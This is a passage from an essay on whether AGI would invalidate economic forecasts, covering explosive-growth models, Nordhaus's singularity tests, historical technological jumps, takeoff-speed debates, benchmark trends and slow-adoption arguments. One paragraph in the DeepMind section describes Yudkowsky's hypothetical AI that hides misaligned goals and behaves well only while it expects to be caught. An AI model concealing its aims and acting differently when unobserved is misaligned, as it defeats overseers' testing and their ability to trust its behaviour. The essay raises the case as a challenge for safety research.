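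Using 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an AI worker as productive as a human would cost around $15,000 in hardware and electricity. At that price, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if it invested at least a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. However, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so it falls tenfold in a little over eight years.

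This calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that chip prices would not rise if demand surged. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. So growth in the first years would depend on how fast companies could build chip factories.

Their other main argument is that if AI workers also improve technology, growth can accelerate even when shortages of land or materials keep output from doubling each time machines and workers double. Based on past American research, they calculate that growth would keep speeding up as long as each doubling raised output by at least about 60%. Land and energy would run short eventually, but they estimate that output could rise about a hundredfold first, enough for 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

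After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100. They warned against much confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Newer work infers what companies expect from how much they invest. America's five largest technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. It uses a model with rare productivity booms to find how large a boom would justify the investment. This is a clever way to measure the firms' expectations, and the firms know more about their own products than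 economists do. But companies have often invested heavily in booms that never came, and each of these firms may also be spending for fear of falling behind the others.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

In a simple hypothetical example, a company has ten workers, each of whom does one of the ten steps needed to make a product. AI then does nine of the steps instantly and for free. If the nine displaced workers can't do the tenth step, the company makes as much as before, because every product still has to wait for the tenth worker. If all nine can learn it, output rises tenfold.

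Real work is less rigid than this, because extra effort on one task can partly make up for a shortage in another. We can use a standard formula from growth theory to calculate how much output would rise if 90% of tasks became free. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers can't move to the remaining tasks | Output if they all can |
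|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.33 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.17 | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 0 (the ten-step company) | no change | 10 times |

A 1.6-fold increase in output would be modest, amounting to less than 5% a year if spread over ten years and little more than 2% a year over twenty. Even a tenfold increase would not be explosive if it took thirty years, because growth would average 8% a year. So automating 90% of the economy's tasks is compatible with growth rates familiar to today's forecasters, provided the elasticity is low and people can't easily move.

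Erdil and Besiroglu use the more favourable column and think elasticities below about a third are implausible. They cite a review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which found an elasticity of between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. This support is weaker than it appears, because the estimates describe how companies substituted machines for workers over decades of small changes. Substitution between tasks could be much harder when some of them are nearly free. The elasticity could also be higher than these estimates, because a machine that can do someone's entire job is an almost perfect substitute for that person, even if earlier tools such as spreadsheets were poor ones.

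Whether workers can change occupations matters just as much. An accountant who loses her job to AI could retrain as a nurse, but retraining her doesn't help if the scarce input is electricity, farmland or the years a drug trial takes. Because AGI would do intellectual work, it would probably leave much physical work undone until robots improved. Many displaced office workers could do some of that work, so the left-hand column is probably too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, though it may be right for particular industries.

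Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that if AI automates tasks at a steady pace and the tasks are complements, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, because the last tasks to be automated were holding back everything else. We should then expect a long period of disappointing growth just before an explosion. Their arithmetic is right, but the explosion requires someone to automate the final tasks. It won't happen if people insist on human judges or no robot can repair old plumbing.

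### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a change had begun. He divided the economy's inputs into information and ordinary "stuff", such as labour, energy and raw materials. If information can readily replace stuff in production (an elasticity of substitution above 1), cheaper computing raises growth without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth.

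He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive every year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, yet their wages rose faster and faster because the economy had become so large. The break came from steady improvement in capital that could replace labour, without any sudden invention.

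Nordhaus then asked whether American data up to about 2015 showed the same signs. He counted a growth rate above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear; the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No; it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
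| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio had been falling slowly |
| Information takes a rising share of capital | Yes, but the critical level is more than a century away |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, unnoticed in the statistics for computing | No |

Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take slightly smaller shares of total spending, as the bottleneck argument predicts. The effect was tiny, lowering growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and several information industries took a larger share even as they became cheaper. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

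That was a fair reading of the data, but the tests are much better at detecting gradual change than abrupt change. He got his dates by extending past trends, although in his own model capital accumulates faster and faster, which would bring the dates forward. More fundamentally, the tests measure only how well existing machines replace people. If AGI arrived next year, it could raise the elasticity at once, and there would have been no sign of this in earlier data.

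The final version, Nordhaus (2021), came out before large language models were widely used. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned his six signs into a regularly updated set of indicators, with fixed rules for judging the strength of evidence from each. The lab cautions that its indicators would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but are "not necessarily proof" that it is coming.

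Productivity is the sign that has changed most visibly. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks that years of investment in AI are beginning to pay off, but wants to see several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend. The fund manager GSFM, in *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), put the increase over the year to the first quarter of 2026 at 2.9%. It suspects that much of this is a statistical effect of spending on data centres, which raises output but requires few workers.

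*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the figures are hard to interpret. Through 2025, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew about as fast as before. That slowdown is as large as the rise in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson found. Companies may need fewer people because they use AI, or they may be shedding workers they had kept on after the pandemic. Growth in capital input fell too, which doesn't fit a boom driven by machines replacing people. It also means Nordhaus's fourth sign, capital growing ever faster relative to output, had still not appeared.

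Productivity growing at 2.7% a year would double in 26 years instead of 50. That would matter a great deal for pensions and public debt, but even if AI caused the entire increase, 2.7% is far below 20% or 30% a year. Unmeasured growth is also unlikely to make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

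### What would change each side's mind

Someone who expects explosive growth should reconsider if AI systems could do nearly all office work for a small fraction of a salary, companies had used them freely for ten years, and the world economy was still growing by 3% a year. Slow adoption might explain the result, so the best evidence would come from companies that had already automated everything they could. If those companies produced little more than their competitors, the remaining human tasks would be limiting their output, and faster adoption elsewhere would not raise growth much.

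One test of whether bottlenecks will hold is how long a machine workforce takes to produce goods worth its own cost. In the example with $50,000 machines, it takes six months. If robots and AI systems in real factories got close to that, including the cost of their buildings and electricity, owners could expand the workforce very quickly. Spending is another test, because when AI makes a kind of work much cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that its share of total spending rises. Nordhaus's long record of consumer spending would then be a poor guide to the future.

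Hanson's forecast is more specific and so easier to refute, though perhaps not soon. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will shift, in no more than five years, to doubling at least every month. If growth rose to 10% a year and stayed there for two decades, it would contradict the pattern he predicts, along with nearly every economic forecast made today.

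A few years of very fast growth would not settle the dispute over bottlenecks, whose effect becomes clear only after the number of machine workers has grown several-fold. During the first part of a boom, sceptics could reasonably still expect bottlenecks to slow growth, and they might be right.

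## Do technologies, AI included, usually advance without jumps?

Forecasters could adjust to an economic boom that built up over decades, but perhaps not to one that followed a sudden leap in what AI can do. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common such leaps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) draws on about five years of collecting cases and covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

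### How the researchers found and measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt forward. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for measures, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and kept those with usable data.

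For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach it. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted every jump of more than ten years and called it "large" if it was at least 100 years. They called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out from any plausible continuation of that trend.

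They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many came from data so patchy that a departure from the trend meant little. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and they occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, including the building of Egypt's first great stone pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first non-stop flight across it.

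Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace warns that the pattern was a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't simply assume that the old growth rate will continue from the new level.

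### Nuclear weapons and chess programs

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match the blast from one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to a little under 2. With nuclear weapons, it reached 4,500 by 1945 and 5 million by 1960, according to Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

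Early atomic bombs did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. Grace's data fit this idea, with an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for single product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 for all other measures. But generals in 1945 surely cared about more than the price of explosive power, including how many aircraft it took to destroy a city, which fell from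 hundreds to one.

Chess programs improved far more smoothly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and the association had introduced faster computers at about that time. Programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, according to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*.

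Progress in the game of Go looked more abrupt. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes how Go programs went in six months from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. They had improved fairly gradually before that. The AI Impacts study included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and the image recognition trend rests on two years of competition results. The study therefore provides much more evidence about technology in general than about AI.

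### Does AGI belong in this set?

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of its trends. Its researchers went looking for jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. An online post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to allow for this. Its writer examined 50 technologies, found "big" jumps in 12, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the writer thought might still be too high.

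Which of the study's numbers to use also depends on the question. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which suggests about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. But for AGI, the question is whether the particular advance that takes AI to the human level will come as part of a jump. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, so 14% is a better starting point than 1%, though it too is probably an overestimate.

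Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them harder to detect in fast-moving fields. Explosives had improved so slowly that their power took about six centuries to double, so a sudden doubling would have counted as a very large jump. Effective compute in AI has been growing about tenfold a year, so a jump of just ten years would require a ten-billion-fold gain. AI could therefore advance suddenly enough to upset nearly every forecast without counting as a jump in a study like this one, so a smooth record by this measure is only weak reassurance.

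Some causes of the nuclear jump don't apply to AI. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, and then the American government suddenly spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on building it. AGI will not attract such a sudden investment because it has already attracted so much. America's five largest technology firms together spent more than $23 billion on buildings and equipment in an average month of 2025. But the bomb also used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a much better way of training models could be AI's equivalent. If someone discovered one, all the chips that companies have already bought would become more useful at once.

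### Christiano's argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the invention itself. If many people are trying and the worse version would be nearly as valuable, someone will make it first. Companies should therefore already be using very powerful AI systems, and the economy should already be growing unusually fast, before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Brooks also expects lesser machines to come first, but he expects the process to take centuries and Christiano does not.

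Christiano also proposed a test for telling a slow AI "takeoff" from a fast one, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes. In a slow takeoff, the world economy completes a four-year doubling before it begins its first one-year doubling. If the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, the takeoff is fast. At the time of that article, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

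"Slow" is relative here. Suppose the economy grows at 3% a year, and the growth rate then rises smoothly by the same proportion every year.

| Growth rate multiplies each year by | Time until the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of output in the four years before that | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 years | 3.0 times | Slow |
| 2 | 4.0 years | 1.9 times | Fast, just |
| 3 | 2.3 years | 1.4 times | Fast |

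None of these economies jumps. A takeoff counts as slow if the growth rate itself multiplies by less than about 1.9 each year, so a slow takeoff could still bring the economy from ordinary growth to doubling annually in little more than four years. Governments plan many roads and power stations over longer periods than that. Almost every long-range economic forecast would fail in a slow takeoff as well as in a fast one.

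AI could also improve gradually and still fail the test. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is tiny, it can grow very fast without much effect on the total. By the time the effect is large, AI may be close to transforming everything.

A reply in the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, compares two growth rates for AI output, assuming that it adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans do, because the total then goes from 200 to 400 while AI output goes from 100 to 300. In the four years before, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100 and human output grew a little, so the economy had already more than doubled, which makes the takeoff slow. If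 AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as humans. The economy has then grown by only about 70% in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The writer had originally given a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and raised this to 40–50%.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2021 reply to Christiano's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful technology has precursors but denied that the precursors need to have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so, but it was useless as a source of power. Grace had already pointed out that this comparison is about how a single pile goes from almost inert to highly reactive as people add fuel, not about the jump in explosive power.

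Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, and only a modest number of genetic changes separate the two species, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and those brains later proved capable of metallurgy and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concluded that a small improvement to a mind's design can open up a vast range of skills all at once, and that AI developers might stumble on such an improvement.

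Christiano had discussed this example in his essay. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so animals changed gradually in those respects, while abilities it didn't select for, such as building reactors, could change abruptly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise gradually. A participant in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* added that this doesn't require people to be cleverer than evolution, because even if they were just as clumsy, they would still be choosing AI systems for their usefulness.

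Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might develop differently from humans but not why it would. If no useful kind of mind lies between a chimpanzee's and a human's, developers cannot build one, however much effort they put in.

Events since 2021 have given both Christiano and Yudkowsky some support. Language models became useful for many kinds of work while still well below human level at others, and this substantial stage between useless and human-level AI favours Christiano. But he also expected such systems to speed up the economy noticeably before anything more powerful arrived, and growth has stayed close to its old path, as Yudkowsky predicted it would until the end. Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow institutions would limit the effect of weaker AI, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference when approval takes months. The test remains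 open because the world economy has not yet doubled in either four years or one.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also relies on AI advancing without jumps. It assumes that general capabilities will not leap as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. If that holds, developers could test their safety methods on each new system and discover mistaken assumptions before the stakes became much higher. They would also need to plan only for the abilities likely to appear over the next few increases in scale.

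DeepMind's assumption places no limit on how fast AI improves each year. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute improves models by one step, which at present rates happens about once a year. If automation raised the growth of effective compute to a thousandfold a year, models would improve by one step every four months. The assumption would hold equally well in both cases, but in the second, a regulator who reviewed AI systems once a year would find them three steps ahead of those in the previous review.

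Behaviour may change abruptly even when ability improves gradually. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system with goals its developers would dislike. If it could hide only 95% of the evidence of what it was doing, it would expect to be found out and so would behave well, but if it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason to behave. A slight improvement in concealment could therefore change its conduct completely, and tests on the earlier system would have found nothing wrong. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on testing one system to learn about the next. The example doesn't show that AI systems will have such goals, and developers who could read a system's intentions from its internal workings would not have to rely on its behaviour.

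### How the choice of measure can create a jump

Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on what people measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A ship took more than a week, so for short messages the cable was a jump equal to more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But a ship could carry a long letter as quickly as a short one, so it was still faster than the cable for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

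The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 400 years if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. However, the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If all large ships were on that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve soon stopped predicting ship size, because by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

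The same problem caused a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected tasks, including some in arithmetic, at which smaller models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. A model got no credit for a sum unless every digit was right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved steadily with size.

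To see why, suppose an answer has ten digits and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Most of the improvement in single digits comes before the model can get many whole answers right, so someone who looked only at whole answers would see almost no progress and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that a better measure could make such a rise predictable. But usefulness can still jump when the underlying ability grows smoothly, because users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number, for example, can go to the wrong person.

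### The record to 2026

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score reached 142 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

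The index therefore began rising faster in 2024 and has risen fairly steadily since. It shows no obvious jump, but extending the slower trend from April 2024 would have given a forecast about 17 points too low for September 2026, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness, so the score alone doesn't show whether AI's usefulness sped up by the same amount.

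METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter standard of 80% success, and Anthropic later estimated doubling times close to four months. Even small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in task length.

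| Doubling time | Growth in one year | One-hour tasks become, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 290 hours |

GPT-4 could manage tasks of three and a half minutes and GPT-5 tasks of about three and a half hours, according to METR's January figures. In March 2026 METR changed its calculations, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. METR's trend can no longer be used to detect a jump, since a model that could manage 20-hour tasks and one that could manage 200-hour tasks might both be rated "at least 16".

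The most abrupt rise in scores in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, no leading AI model scored more than 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages what information stays available to it. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, so the foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

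A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months is startling even without the higher figure. But a new test has no earlier trend to depart from, and AI Impacts counts a result as a jump only if there are at least two earlier ones. Test designers also choose puzzles that current models fail, so every such test starts near zero, and a score can't go above 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that models often max out leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A series of such tests will show one steep climb after another, even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. The speed of this climb does show that a score near zero in March was no evidence that models would still fail in September.

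Epoch's index and METR's task lengths suggest that AI progress has mostly changed pace instead of jumping. Neither measure shows why the pace changed. The causes may include AI's help with research, greater spending and new training methods.

### When steady progress has a sudden effect

*AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes the writer Andy Jones, who says that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite fit together, because by the Elo formula a gain of 50 points a year takes about 15 years to turn a 90% score into 10%. His starting date is also hard to reconcile with Kasparov's defeat in 1997, although Deep Blue was far more powerful than an ordinary computer. But he is right that steady gains took programs from usually losing to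 grandmasters to usually beating them.

| Years before or after program and player are equal | Program's lead in Elo points | Program's average score per game |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before | −750 | 0.01 |
| 10 before | −500 | 0.05 |
| 5 before | −250 | 0.19 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 after | 250 | 0.81 |
| 10 after | 500 | 0.95 |
| 15 after | 750 | 0.99 |

The rating rises by the same amount in every row, but most of the change in results happens in the middle ten years. Jones makes a similar point about horses. Engineers had developed engines for 120 years with little effect on the number of American horses, and then 90% of the horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Someone who forecast the number of horses from past numbers alone would have had no warning of the drop.

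Forecasters who watch the right trend can sometimes see such a break coming. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump came when an aeroplane first had enough range to cross the ocean, not from a sudden increase in aeroplanes' speed. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 already flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liner of 1909, and aeroplanes improved every year after that, so they were far faster than liners by the time one could make the crossing.

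The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey needs an initial speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump.

The more widely the performance thresholds for using AI are spread, the more gradual its effects will be. Suppose an AI system's error rate halves every year. If every employer will use it once the rate falls below 1%, nobody uses it as the rate falls from 16% to 2%, and then everybody adopts it in the same year. If some employers will accept errors of 10% and others insist on 0.1%, the same steady improvement spreads adoption over between six and seven years. Christiano's argument depends on thresholds being spread out, so that weaker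 systems can do plenty of paid work, while Yudkowsky's depends on a single threshold, such as general intelligence itself, at which AI becomes able to do many kinds of work at once.

Even widely spread thresholds might not leave much time. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, in which computing power and research drive gradual improvement. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The article compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but would still kill most people who tried to ski down them. A statistical office that surveyed employers once a year would get about three readings between 20% and 100%, and might reasonably treat the first as a temporary fluctuation.

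## Would institutions and industry absorb AGI slowly?

Even if AI systems went from being able to do a fifth of jobs to all of them in three years, employers might take decades to adopt them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. About two weeks later, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they argued that no capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, AGI could arrive without invalidating many economic forecasts for the following ten years.

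### From invention to reorganised work

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from a new method to its full economic effect into four steps.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Building a product | A code editor with AI built in | Models can do more than they can do reliably |
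| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Companies, laws and norms have to change |

An AI product that is capable but unreliable can lose most of its value. Suppose an AI system processes 98% of a company's invoices correctly. If nobody can tell which 2% are wrong, someone still has to check them all. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital trials of AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, and found that such systems often fail in real use.

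Adaptation is the least predictable step because it often requires many organisations to act together, and a better AI model does not speed up reforms of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm done by the delay.

Narayanan also thinks that slow adoption holds back invention. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, asks "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If it can't, slow adoption would delay AGI itself. This is more plausible for nursing or management than for programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers without waiting for customers.

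Narayanan uses radiology to warn against predicting the future of jobs from AI capabilities. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no ability at which radiologists clearly beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But software that reads scans can't consult with a surgeon or explain a result to a patient, while AGI might do both.

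### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the normal-technology thesis. It says that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the technology. It calls this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. That is true of the claim that AI must be deployed before it can change much, which holds even in the fastest takeoff, but people dispute how long each step takes.

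Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that "normal" does not mean predictable. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought those about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. They do not try to describe the world beyond the advanced AI they foresee, which they consider as unpredictable as computers were at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They therefore agree with people who expect a fast takeoff that forecasting fails beyond some point, but they place that point much later.

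The online post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Genewein and colleagues use "normal technology" for AI whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, which is a more modest outcome than the comparison with electricity implies.

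Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the impression that AI is spreading quickly to a cognitive bias, but they now think there is a good reason for it. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home. Today a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say most decide not to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

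That example also counts against them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. One product change removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year, and users didn't have to learn anything.

Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thought the essay should have said much more about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. They acknowledge in a footnote, though, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Their reply is convincing when the bottleneck is a law or a building site, but less so when it is a shortage of people who can do the work, because AGI could do that work.

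### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks reaches similar conclusions from his experience in robotics. In an August 2026 essay, he argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four time scales.

| What takes time | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks |
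| Generating hype | Very fast; he gives no figure | Adverts for AI agents on San Francisco buses: none in mid-2025, everywhere a year later |
| Spreading a well-engineered product | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, and its free successor Linux, begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of large-scale use | Home electricity, air transport, shipping containers |

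If AGI arrived in 2034 and followed the last row, it would not reshape the economy until 2084 at the earliest.

Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of slow hardware. In 1987, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan crossed the United States with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Brooks first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. The night before he published the essay, one of them dropped him at the wrong place, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

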